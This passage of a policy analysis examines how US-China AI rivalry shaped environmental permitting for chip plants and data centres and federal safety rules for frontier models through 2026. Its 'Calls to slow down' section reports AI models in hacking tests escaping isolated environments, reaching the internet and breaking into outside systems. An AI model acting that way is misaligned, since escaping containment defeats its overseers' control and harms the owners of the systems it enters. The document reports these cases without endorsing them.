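This law is the best evidence that rivalry with China has weakened an environmental limit. Biden had ambitious climate targets, so general hostility to regulation can't explain why he signed it. Lobbying may have contributed, since chipmakers wanted the exemption and Kiggans said defence companies in Silicon Valley had asked for faster approvals. But the rivalry was mostly about reliance on Asian factories for chips of all kinds, including those in cars and washing machines, and only in small part about a lead in AI.

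The exemption probably sped up construction less than its supporters hoped. A plant could use the first route only if construction had begun by the deadline, three months after Biden signed the law, so review hadn't stopped it from starting. Some companies may have broken ground early to meet that deadline. For the others, the main benefit was a lower risk that a review or lawsuit would interrupt the work.

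### Two orders with the same rationale

On 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office, Biden issued executive order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). His staff called AI infrastructure a "national security imperative" in the press release, *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). On 23 July, Trump revoked that order and issued executive order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*.

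| | Biden's order | Trump's order |
|---|---|---|
| Security argument | Keep powerful AI from adversaries and stay ahead of competitors who are already racing | Extend the lead in technologies essential to national security |
| Main projects covered | Frontier AI data centres on federal land | Data centres that need over 100 megawatts, and the power, chip and network projects that support them, on any land |
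| Power | New clean power that matches the data centre's use hour by hour | Gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other sources that can run on demand |
| NEPA review | One broad study for later reviews to build on, dedicated staff and new categorical exclusions | New categorical exclusions, and a presumption that subsidies below half of a project's cost need no review |
| Land | At least three sites each from the Defense and Energy departments, preferably away from polluted areas | Federal sites, including military bases, and contaminated industrial land |
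| Air and water rules | Help for developers to get permits and comply with them | Instructions to rewrite rules that affect these projects |

Biden's order was also meant to speed up construction. It required agencies to issue every permit for the federal sites by the end of 2025 if they lawfully could, and the data centres were to run at full capacity by the end of 2027. The clean-power condition allowed fossil fuels only if the plant captured at least 90% of its carbon dioxide. But officials could relax the condition if it conflicted with national security or the public interest, and it never applied to data centres on private land. Trump revoked the order after six months, before anyone could have finished a data centre under it. The revocation therefore removed a strict clean-power condition from only perhaps half a dozen sites. It also removed a safety limit, because Biden had wanted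 companies on those sites to let the government's AI Safety Institute evaluate their models.

Trump's order covers many more projects than the 2024 law and would let larger subsidies skip environmental review. Under the 2024 law, a $20 billion chip plant could receive up to $2 billion in grants without a NEPA review. Trump's order presumes that the same plant could receive just under $10 billion without one, as long as the agency doesn't closely control how the company uses the money. Courts could reject that reading of the law.

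The White House published its AI Action Plan at the same time. The plan says environmental permitting makes it "almost impossible" to build at the necessary speed, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2025). It also promises to reject "radical climate dogma and bureaucratic red tape", as another law firm, Mitchell Williams, quotes. It recommends categorical exclusions for data centres and opposes the "premature decommissioning" of power plants, according to the trade publication Utility Dive.

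Both presidents appealed to security, which can help explain what their orders have in common: access to federal land, new categorical exclusions and a search for nationwide water permits. That appeal can't by itself explain why Biden's order required clean power and Trump's promoted coal. Biden treated clean energy as part of the contest, writing that the United States "must not be surpassed" in supporting it. In its fact sheet on Trump's order, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, the White House criticizes Biden's "DEI and climate requirements" (DEI is short for diversity, equity and inclusion) but doesn't estimate how much delay they would have caused.

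By mid-August 2026 the administration had committed about $4 billion to stop offshore wind projects that could have powered more than 15 million homes, according to Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no ‘emergency'*. A government that only wanted more electricity would be unlikely to pay companies not to produce it. The race could still justify allowing gas. It had arguably become more urgent by July 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, and finding new clean power for every hour of the day takes time. Data centres also run day and night, which favours power plants that don't depend on the weather.

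### Air permits

Trump's order directed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to develop or change rules that affect data centres. The table lists the main changes to air rules since then that affect data centres. It draws on the National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review?* (2026) and other legal and official accounts.

| Change | Status in October 2026 | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
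| Lighter rules for "temporary" gas turbines (January 2026) | Final | Simpler compliance and permitting |
| Foundations and building shells allowed before an air permit (May 2026) | Proposed | Clearer rules and faster data-centre construction |
| States may drop public notice for minor-source permits (July 2026) | Proposed | More discretion for states |
| No Acid Rain Program for off-grid power plants (July 2026) | Guidance | AI dominance, national security and household electricity bills |
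| Fewer chances to reopen a construction permit at the operating stage (September 2026) | Final | The agency's reading of the Clean Air Act since 2017 |

Only the Acid Rain guidance came with a direct appeal to AI competition. Aaron Szabo, who runs the agency's air office, said in an EPA press release (2026) that keeping America's AI dominance was "essential to national security and economic prosperity". The only example in the guidance is a gas plant of about 500 megawatts that would power the data centre next door, according to Mondaq's *Islanded, But Not Unregulated Or Unchallenged* (2026). Yet this change may be one of the least harmful, because the programme mainly limits sulphur dioxide, which gas plants emit very little of, and the other air rules still apply. A bigger loss may be emissions data, because power plants in the programme must monitor their emissions continuously and report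 them.

The May proposal would matter more to developers, who currently can't pour many kinds of foundation until they have an air permit. The National Law Review's *Data Centers and Air Quality* (2026) explains that they would still build at their own risk, because a state could refuse the permit or demand a different design. Critics of such rules often worry that a half-finished building puts pressure on the officials deciding whether to grant the permit.

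The July proposal on public notice wouldn't change any pollution limit, but under it neighbours might not hear about a project until it was too late to object. The EPA received more than 4,200 comments on the proposal (Jones, 2026, *Data Center Permits Draw EPA Rule Pushback*). It also covers chemical factories and plants that sterilise equipment with ethylene oxide, a toxic gas, although the AI race is no reason to tell fewer people about those.

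The EPA's January turbine rule made the 2006 limits on nitrogen oxides, which cause smog, stricter for many new turbines. But the new limits are much weaker than those the agency proposed in 2024 under Biden, and turbines that stay in one place for up to 24 months fall into a less strict category. Mondaq's *EPA Tightens NOx Standards For New Stationary Combustion Turbines* reports that the rule should cut national emissions by at most a few hundred tons a year by 2032 and save power-plant owners about $87 million over eight years. The agency declined to estimate the health benefits in dollars, although it had routinely done so for earlier rules.

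### xAI's turbines in Mississippi

The largest dispute over on-site power concerns xAI, the AI company owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, draws power from gas turbines in nearby Southaven, Mississippi. The civil rights group NAACP sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI had installed at least 27 turbines, with a capacity of 495 megawatts or more, without the required air permits.

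In July 2025, Mississippi's regulators accepted that the turbines were "mobile" and "temporary" because they would stay on trailers. The plaintiffs estimated that the plant could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). As the site has grown, they have raised their estimate to over 5,000 tons. Neither figure is a measurement, but even the lower one is several times the annual cut in nitrogen oxides expected nationwide from the January turbine rule.

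In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the data centre was "critical to the economy" and to the military (Daly and Condon, 2026, *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit*). A Pentagon official said that the armed forces used a version of xAI's Grok model for targeting and intelligence. Judge Debra Brown refused the request on 19 October, writing that she did not consider the government's national security concerns "relevant" to the case (Truthout, *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*). The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking for a declaration that the government can end such suits (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). On 30 October Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss and ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources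 under Mississippi's air rules. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

The government invoked national security here, but it argued mainly that the military already relied on Grok, not that the United States would fall behind China. Other motives are also plausible. Daly and Condon note that Musk gave more to Trump's presidential campaign than any other donor. The department's legal theory also has little to do with AI. The department argues that the government alone has the final say over enforcing federal law, which would let officials shut down a citizens' lawsuit against any polluter. In a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*, it described such suits as "overly burdensome regulation".

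xAI had its own reasons to hurry. The plant's 495 megawatts are a small part of the tens of gigawatts that AI data centres worldwide had by late 2025, so a year's delay would hardly have changed America's lead over China. It could have cost xAI a good deal of ground against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Emergency orders for coal plants

The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order a power plant to run during an emergency, and the order can temporarily override environmental permits. From 2000 to mid-2025 the Energy Department used this power in 20 events, more than half of them caused by weather. Between May 2025 and early April 2026 it issued 43 orders and extensions, according to POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* (2026). Some of these orders kept open six old plants, totalling about 4.4 gigawatts, where the owners had planned to close units.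 In the first two cases, in Michigan and Pennsylvania, the grid operators had not asked for help.

The reasons varied by plant. For the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, the department cited the threat of blackouts and the power needs of data centres. When Energy Secretary Chris Wright extended the orders for two Indiana plants in March 2026, he spoke of reliable and affordable power for homes, according to T&D World's *U.S. Secretary of Energy Issues Emergency Orders* (2026).

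In June, Energy Secretary Wright cited data centres when he ordered a coal unit in Orlando, Florida, to stay open. The survey he relied on listed only eight new data centres planned for Florida, the fewest of its 15 states, compared with 287 for Virginia. The organisation that monitors grid reliability had rated the region's long-term risk of a shortage as "normal". Central Florida Public Media's *Energy secretary orders OUC to keep a coal-fired power plant running* (2026) also reports that the administration announced $850 million for the coal industry on the same day.

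Demand from data centres is separate from the race with China, since a country with no foreign rival would also need more electricity if its companies built data centres. The timing also suggests that AI was not the original reason. Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office, and the first Campbell order came two months before the AI Action Plan.

On 11 September 2026, a federal appeals court struck down the department's orders to keep the Campbell coal plant open. It found that the department's idea of an emergency "invites frequent federal interventions" that the law doesn't support (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). Wright asked the full court to rehear the case and in November issued a seventh order to keep the plant open (CBS News, *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant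 to stay open*).

### Measured effects so far

It is too early to know whether the new policies have shortened permit times. The two proposals on air permits were not yet final in October 2026, so they can't have sped up any permits. Trump's order allows the government to publish the permit schedules of large data-centre projects on a public dashboard, which could eventually provide figures on permit times. A fair test would compare these projects with similar ones that weren't eligible for faster treatment, because permit times might have fallen anyway.

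The clearest measured pollution comes from Campbell. Between its planned closing date and the end of June 2026, it emitted about 1,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, 2,000 tons of sulphur dioxide and 140 tons of fine particles, according to the Environmental Defense Fund, one of the groups that sued. The fund estimates that this could contribute to about 100 new cases of asthma among the 3,000 people who live nearby. Closing Campbell would not have avoided all of this pollution, since other plants would have had to replace some of its electricity. By September, keeping the plant open had cost $259 million, which its owner wants to recover from customers in 11 states.

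Other plants under emergency orders have polluted much less because they have hardly run. The orders were meant to supply data centres, but by March 2026, three of the five coal plants the government had kept open had produced no electricity since their orders took effect, according to Brown in *Keeping coal online could cost customers billions*. Some needed major repairs, and others were in places where nobody needed the power.

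Emergency orders explain only part of the coal capacity that has stayed open past its planned closure. The Energy Department says that over 17 gigawatts of coal capacity due to close stayed available in 2025, according to FOX 17's *Energy Department orders Michigan coal plant to remain available* (2026). Emergency orders had kept only 4.4 gigawatts open, about a quarter as much, and some of that capacity wasn't coal. The other owners kept their plants open without an order. They may have expected data centres to raise electricity prices, pollution rules to weaken, or the department to issue an order if they tried to close.

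### What holds up a data centre?

Removing an environmental rule speeds up a project only if the rule was delaying it. Under the Clean Air Act, the permitting authority has up to a year to decide on a major permit once the application is complete. The wait for some large gas turbines is more than five years, according to a report from Oak Ridge, a federal laboratory, cited by The Vanguard USA. If a company applies for the permit when it orders the turbines, abolishing the permit would save no time.

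For portable turbines, getting a permit can be the slowest step. xAI installed its first ones in Southaven in about 20 weeks, between 1 August and 18 December 2025, so avoiding a year-long wait for a permit may have saved the company most of a year. Companies choose portable turbines because large ones are scarce and a grid connection can take too long. Shortages of equipment and grid capacity therefore make air permits more of an obstacle, even though the permits didn't cause the shortages.

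This affects which rules come under pressure. A developer in a hurry gains little from a NEPA exemption if its project didn't need a review, but much more if a state decides that dozens of turbines near homes and schools are temporary. The EPA has signalled that it may propose treating some temporary turbines as mobile equipment nationwide, which could give other companies the exemption that xAI claimed.

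Chips are scarce too, and permit reform for data centres can't increase their supply. Environmental review might have mattered more for chip plants, since subsidised plants had to undergo it. Kiggans cited a Georgetown University study which found that the United States builds chip factories more slowly than the rest of the world. That comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to NEPA, and Raimondo's testimony suggests that by 2024 NEPA accounted for little of it.

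Local opposition can stop a project even if it is exempt from federal review, because the exemption doesn't change a county's zoning powers. The exemption may also increase opposition. People who learn about a power plant only when construction starts have lost the chance to ask for changes, so they may go to court or try to vote out the officials who allowed it.

### Would the rules have weakened anyway?

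Several of the changes to air permits began before the AI race. In September 2025 the EPA reinstated a 2017 policy of not second-guessing companies' forecasts of their emissions. The September 2026 rule on operating permits turns an approach from two October 2017 decisions into regulation. A 2020 rule, which a federal court upheld in July 2026, lets companies subtract some emission cuts when working out whether a project needs a major permit. All three policies date from Trump's first term, when hardly anyone in government was worried about a shortage of power for AI. This is good evidence that this administration would have loosened air rules without a rivalry over AI models.

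The administration has also loosened rules that have little to do with data centres. CBS News reports that it has repealed limits on greenhouse gases from coal and gas plants. In its fact sheet on data centres, it boasts of emergency procedures that can approve major mines in under 28 days and of changes to the rules on deep-sea mining. Chips need minerals, but a government making an exception for AI would have no reason to relax so many other rules.

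In May 2025, the Supreme Court narrowed the environmental reviews that NEPA requires for all kinds of projects. The case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. The justices held that an agency needn't study the effects of separate projects, such as the oil wells and refineries the railway would serve. They also told judges to defer to agencies on how detailed a review should be. An agency that approves a data centre on federal land may therefore have less to study about a separate power plant elsewhere that supplies it, and opponents are less likely to win in court. If reviews of data centres become shorter after 2025, this decision will be part of the reason.

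The influence of rivalry is clearest in steps that Trump's opponents also took. Under Biden, Congress exempted chip plants from environmental review because of competition with China, and Biden's order on data centres called for new categorical exclusions from it. A president with a strong environmental programme accepted lighter review in the name of security. But his order kept conditions on clean power and air quality, which suggests that rivalry pushes governments towards faster approval more than towards dirtier energy. Trump's energy policy better explains the support for coal. It is hard to say how much security mattered in the case of the Southaven turbines, compared with Musk's ties to Trump.

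Courts have so far refused to let officials set aside environmental law by declaring an emergency or appealing to security. They could refuse because the laws in question contained no such exception, whereas Congress itself wrote the exemption in the 2024 law on chip plants. In 2026 a House committee approved the Air Permitting Improvements to Protect National Security Act, which would relax permit rules for certain advanced factories and mineral plants in areas with poor air quality and let the president waive some requirements. If it becomes law, a judge hearing a case like the one in Mississippi about one of those factories may have to take national security into account.

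## Has the race blocked safety rules for AI models in the United States?

Environmental law was decades old when the AI buildout began, and officials have mostly argued about how much of it to set aside. The United States had almost no safety limits on AI models before 2023, so the choice has usually been whether to create them. Congress has still not passed a general safety law for frontier models. Opponents of such limits have often invoked China, but how much that argument mattered varies from case to case. In the best-documented case, President Trump cancelled a White House signing ceremony in May 2026 about three hours before it was due to start.

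### Biden's order and California's first bill

Biden's executive order of October 2023 created the first federal duties for developers of frontier models. A company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to notify the government and share the results of its safety tests. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) calls this a light-touch approach that fell well short of what many experts wanted.

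Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Rivalry with China is a poor explanation for this. Republicans had already promised the repeal in their July 2024 platform, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". That passage didn't mention China. Trump also cancelled 77 other Biden measures in the same document, on subjects such as climate and racial equity. He introduced the language of competition three days later, in a new order that made "global AI dominance" the aim of American policy.

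In 2024, California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. The state could have sued those that broke the rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and so might give the public a false sense of security.

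Newsom's veto message didn't mention China. OpenAI had come closer to the race argument in its letter against the bill, saying that AI's importance for American competitiveness and national security called for federal rules instead of state ones. It also warned that engineers would leave California. That threat probably matters more to a governor, because companies could move to Texas far more easily than to China, and Newsom pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

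### Washington against the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the push for the provision in the Senate, argued that differing state rules would hold America back against China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision.

The margin of the vote overstates the opposition to the provision. Cruz had agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, and after she backed out, even supporters of the provision voted to drop it. Still, the argument about the race had not persuaded everyone in the president's own party. Blackburn was worried about children's safety online and about musicians whose voices AI can copy, and many Republican governors wanted to keep their own states' laws.

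Trump then tried to curb state AI laws by executive order. The order, issued in December 2025, described the United States as being in "a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI. It created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the order could work only through the courts or by making states fear for their funding.

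It did not deter New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models, the following week. Newsom had signed a similar law, SB 53, in California in September 2025. Both rely mainly on disclosure, and California's law lacks SB 1047's compulsory audits and shutdown requirement. New York's legislature had passed a version that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of serious harm, but Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law. States have therefore been able to pass disclosure rules despite the race argument, but the provisions that could have stopped a model's release were dropped. Those provisions were also the most expensive for companies, so lobbying could explain their removal as easily as rivalry could.

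The White House soon made exceptions to its own policy. In May 2026 it gave OpenAI approval to seek new state regulations, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*. An administration convinced that state rules would make America lose its lead would be unlikely to do that, so the White House may have objected mainly to rules that the companies didn't want.

### A model that finds security flaws

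In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, so they could repair their software before criminals had similar tools. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of financial firms, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

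The White House began to control access to Mythos without any formal rule. Kahn (2026) writes in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that it reportedly blocked Anthropic from adding more companies to its list of partners. The White House didn't apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although that model was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute.

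Trump's advisers disagreed about what to do next. Kevin Hassett, who ran the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him, though she wanted the government to act. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* describes two factions. Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, saw Mythos as a security emergency, while David Sacks and his allies in venture capital saw it as a competitive asset that needed protection from American regulators.

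Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces in full the draft order that came out of these arguments. The order was mild. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether its model was one of them. If it was, the developer could let the government examine it for up to 90 days before giving it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose these partners together, and the partners would have time to fix their systems before the model's public release.

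Under the draft, the 90 days ended when the trusted partners got the model, so the public could have waited longer. Most news reports instead described the period as a wait before public release. No company had to take part, and the draft stated that nothing in this part of the order authorised compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

### The cancelled signing

Trump was due to sign the order in the Oval Office on the afternoon of Thursday 21 May, with technology executives around him. *Silicon override* (2026), a newspaper account based on interviews with unnamed officials, gives the most detail about how the plan collapsed. Sacks had left his White House post in March but still advised the president. When officials briefed him on the order earlier that week, he said he could accept it, although he wanted a shorter review period. On Wednesday night, Sacks began to object. By most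 accounts, he called Trump on Thursday morning without telling the officials who had drafted the order.

Sacks told Trump that the reviews could slow innovation and make the United States lose the AI race to China. He also warned that a voluntary system might become compulsory in practice, that it could delay small updates to existing models, and that a later administration might abuse it. White House officials countered that small updates wouldn't have to wait and that a future president could impose a stricter system whether or not Trump signed this one.

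Supporters of the order also cited China as a reason for it. Some officials argued that without a review process, China could turn new American models against the United States. Both sides therefore claimed to be protecting the country, but they disagreed about whether a slower American industry or an unprepared one was the greater danger.

Announcing the cancellation to reporters, Trump said "We're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", according to Binkley (2026) in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*. He also said the order "could've been a blocker", Gold and Holmes report in *White House postpones executive order on AI*. *Silicon override* adds that he was talking about AI's benefits to the American economy.

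It is less clear who persuaded Trump, and only Sacks's part is beyond serious dispute. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk replied that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign, and that he, Musk, still didn't know what was in the order. Meta also said that Zuckerberg's call came after Trump declined to sign. *Silicon override* partly supports Musk and Meta, placing both calls on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had postponed the signing but before he told his staff that the order could not go ahead.

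Two other explanations did not involve China. One of Axios' sources said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was something "doomers" wanted. Some reports claimed that Trump was annoyed because several chief executives couldn't attend and planned to send deputies, a theory Gizmodo mentions.

### Twelve days later

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the order by persuading Trump that he couldn't put off a framework indefinitely, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that their models would only become more powerful. Trump approved the order on the night of 1 June, after a meeting that Sacks joined by phone, and signed it in private the next day.

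The signed text, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is almost the same as the draft.

| | Draft of May 2026 | Order signed on 2 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Who decides which models are covered | Director of the National Security Agency | The same |
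| Compulsory licensing | Not authorised | Not authorised, in identical words |
| Commerce Department's representative | Head of its standards institute | The commerce secretary, acting through the head of the institute |

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who credited Sacks with shortening the review, keeping it voluntary and restricting it to advanced models. But the May draft was already voluntary and covered only frontier models, so he gained little between the two texts beyond cutting the review by 60 days. In the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), managing director Sean Cooksey, formerly Vice President Vance's lawyer, called the revision a minor win for the industry and thought that Sacks had lost the larger fight.

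Commentators disagree about how much the order mattered. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls it a notable departure for an administration that had resisted almost anything that might impede AI. CSIS doubts it changed much in practice, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let a Commerce Department centre test their models before release.

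### China or the companies?

On 21 May Trump refused a voluntary review, citing the lead over China. He accepted one on 2 June, although China's position had not changed in those 12 days. According to WIRED, the industry had by then come to support the order, and Trump felt there was enough agreement among the companies on a 30-day period. This suggests that the companies' consent mattered more than the state of the race.

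But an official who cared only about the race might also have asked for a shorter review. China was about six or seven months behind, so a 90-day delay would use up almost half of the US lead, and a 30-day delay about 15%. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, supported the order but accepted that a 90-day delay was a real disadvantage in a fast-moving race. They also questioned whether the government had enough staff, noting that companies had recently released six models in three months. If all six had counted as covered models and the government had reviewed each for 90 days, it would have had about six under review at any time, compared with two under a 30-day limit.

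These figures are upper limits, because a review delays a release only if the company would otherwise have released the model sooner. Anthropic was already keeping Mythos from the public. Sacks made this point on a podcast that month, arguing that government approvals were "solving a problem that didn't really exist" because companies were holding back such models anyway. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the reviews would make America lose the race. If a company is going to hold a model back for three months, the government can examine it during that time without delaying its release. Sacks's argument about the race is stronger for later models, which companies might want to release at once. Even then, a delay would hardly narrow the gap if Chinese developers catch up mainly by copying American models.

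The companies wanted different things, so their interests don't offer a simple explanation either. Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the voluntary reviews, and some developers wanted them to last no more than 14 days. If the reports about Musk and Zuckerberg are right, the objections came from the heads of two companies that were trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. They may have feared that a review would delay a release and lose them their best chance to get ahead, whereas a cautious leader would lose little from a review it would have carried out anyway. This is only a guess, and both men deny having influenced the decision.

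The race argument probably helped Sacks get Trump's attention, since the president repeated it within hours. It had little effect on the rule, at most delaying the order by 12 days and shortening the optional review by 60 days. Trump might well have done the same without a Chinese competitor, given how little he likes regulation.

### A licence by letter

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out new licensing powers, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department used an "is-informed letter", which lets it impose export controls on a single company without writing a general rule. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for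 Anthropic.

Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It presumably did so because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. The June order did not prevent any of this, because its ban on licensing applied only to powers created by the same section of the order, and the department was using export law.

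The controls lasted until 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. According to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026), OpenAI made significant changes to the model at the government's request. Both companies considered the demands excessive for the safety problems officials had found.

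This was the strictest limit the federal government has put on a frontier model, and it came from an administration that thought a voluntary 90-day review might make America lose the race. The government never published its directive to Anthropic, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out, so outsiders can't judge how serious the danger was. Bad relations between the government and Anthropic may also have contributed to the directive. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute, and OpenAI, which had a comparable model, received a request instead of a ban.

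Frazier and Rozenshtein predicted something like this after Trump cancelled the May signing, writing that opponents of an orderly process were choosing indiscriminate and panicked regulation later. Trump signed the order before the June controls, but officials hadn't yet designed the review process, so they used the legal tool they had. An 18-day shutdown without warning may well have harmed Anthropic more than a planned review that its engineers could have worked around.

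### The regulator that stalled

The shutdown gave companies a reason to want clearer rules. By July the administration was considering an independent body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokerage firms pay for and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Bessent had helped to develop the plan. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a similar plan, in which technical experts would test models for cyber and biological dangers and the industry would cover the cost. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk all praised his proposal. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) had suggested such a body in April, and Google took up the idea in June.

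Moonshot released Kimi K3 during this debate, and both sides could again use a new Chinese model to support their case. Sacks called it the result of America "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. But a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal also says that officials sped up their work on clearer rules after the model set off a fall in AI shares. A Chinese success can lead officials to want either fewer rules or rules that companies can plan around.

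The administration circulated a draft order to create a new AI regulator, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. There is no good public evidence that fear of China was the cause. The plan was much like one that the heads of several leading American AI companies had praised.

The voluntary reviews got further, and officials finished the framework for them in August, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework was still not public on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so voters and rival governments couldn't see what companies had agreed to do or whether the reviews were delaying anything.

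### Calls to slow down

Over the summer of 2026, concern shifted from people misusing AI models to the behaviour of the models themselves. OpenAI disclosed that models in its hacking tests had escaped from isolated environments, reached the internet and broken into outside systems. Anthropic later reported several cases in which its models had reached other organisations' systems during tests, according to Business Standard.

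In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow the development of frontier models, although he had told senators in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown and said that the United States had to keep its lead over China. This is a clearer case than the cancelled signing, because a slowdown would necessarily delay development, while a review of finished models might not.

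In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, Axios reported. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

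The September pause lasted 11 days, or about a twentieth of the American lead. OpenAI, which was competing with Anthropic and Google as well as China, evidently thought it could stop for that long. But it chose when to stop and when to start again, and its rivals were free to carry on. It also kept selling, and on 29 September, in the middle of the pause, it introduced a range of more autonomous products, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). That same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

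The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed, would go much further than a pause of a few days. The race argument is strongest against a ban like this, because the law would bind American developers but not Chinese ones. At their present pace, Chinese developers would take six or seven months to reach the point where the Americans had stopped. Supporters of a ban need either an agreement with China or a belief that superintelligence would be about as disastrous in American hands as in Chinese ones.

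### The White House Accord

Trump's answer to the summer's incidents was a one-page agreement, which he signed at the White House on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
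2. An internal team checks that these controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees repairs.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. Companies choose their own auditors, and the accord sets no common testing method. Executives from Microsoft, Amazon and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The signatories agreed that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

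None of the four layers limits how fast a company builds. A company must repair any fault it finds, but it doesn't have to stop training during the repair or wait for the auditor before releasing a model. It could keep every promise in the accord and still build as fast as its chips allow, which is why Gan's model of the race, described earlier, shows no change in pace.

The measures the companies accepted would also delay them fairly little, since Scott Alexander estimates that testing and outside audits add a matter of days. So the accord includes the kinds of safety work that hardly affect the US lead over China and leaves out the one kind that would affect it more. This fits well with Trump's stated reason for refusing a slowdown.

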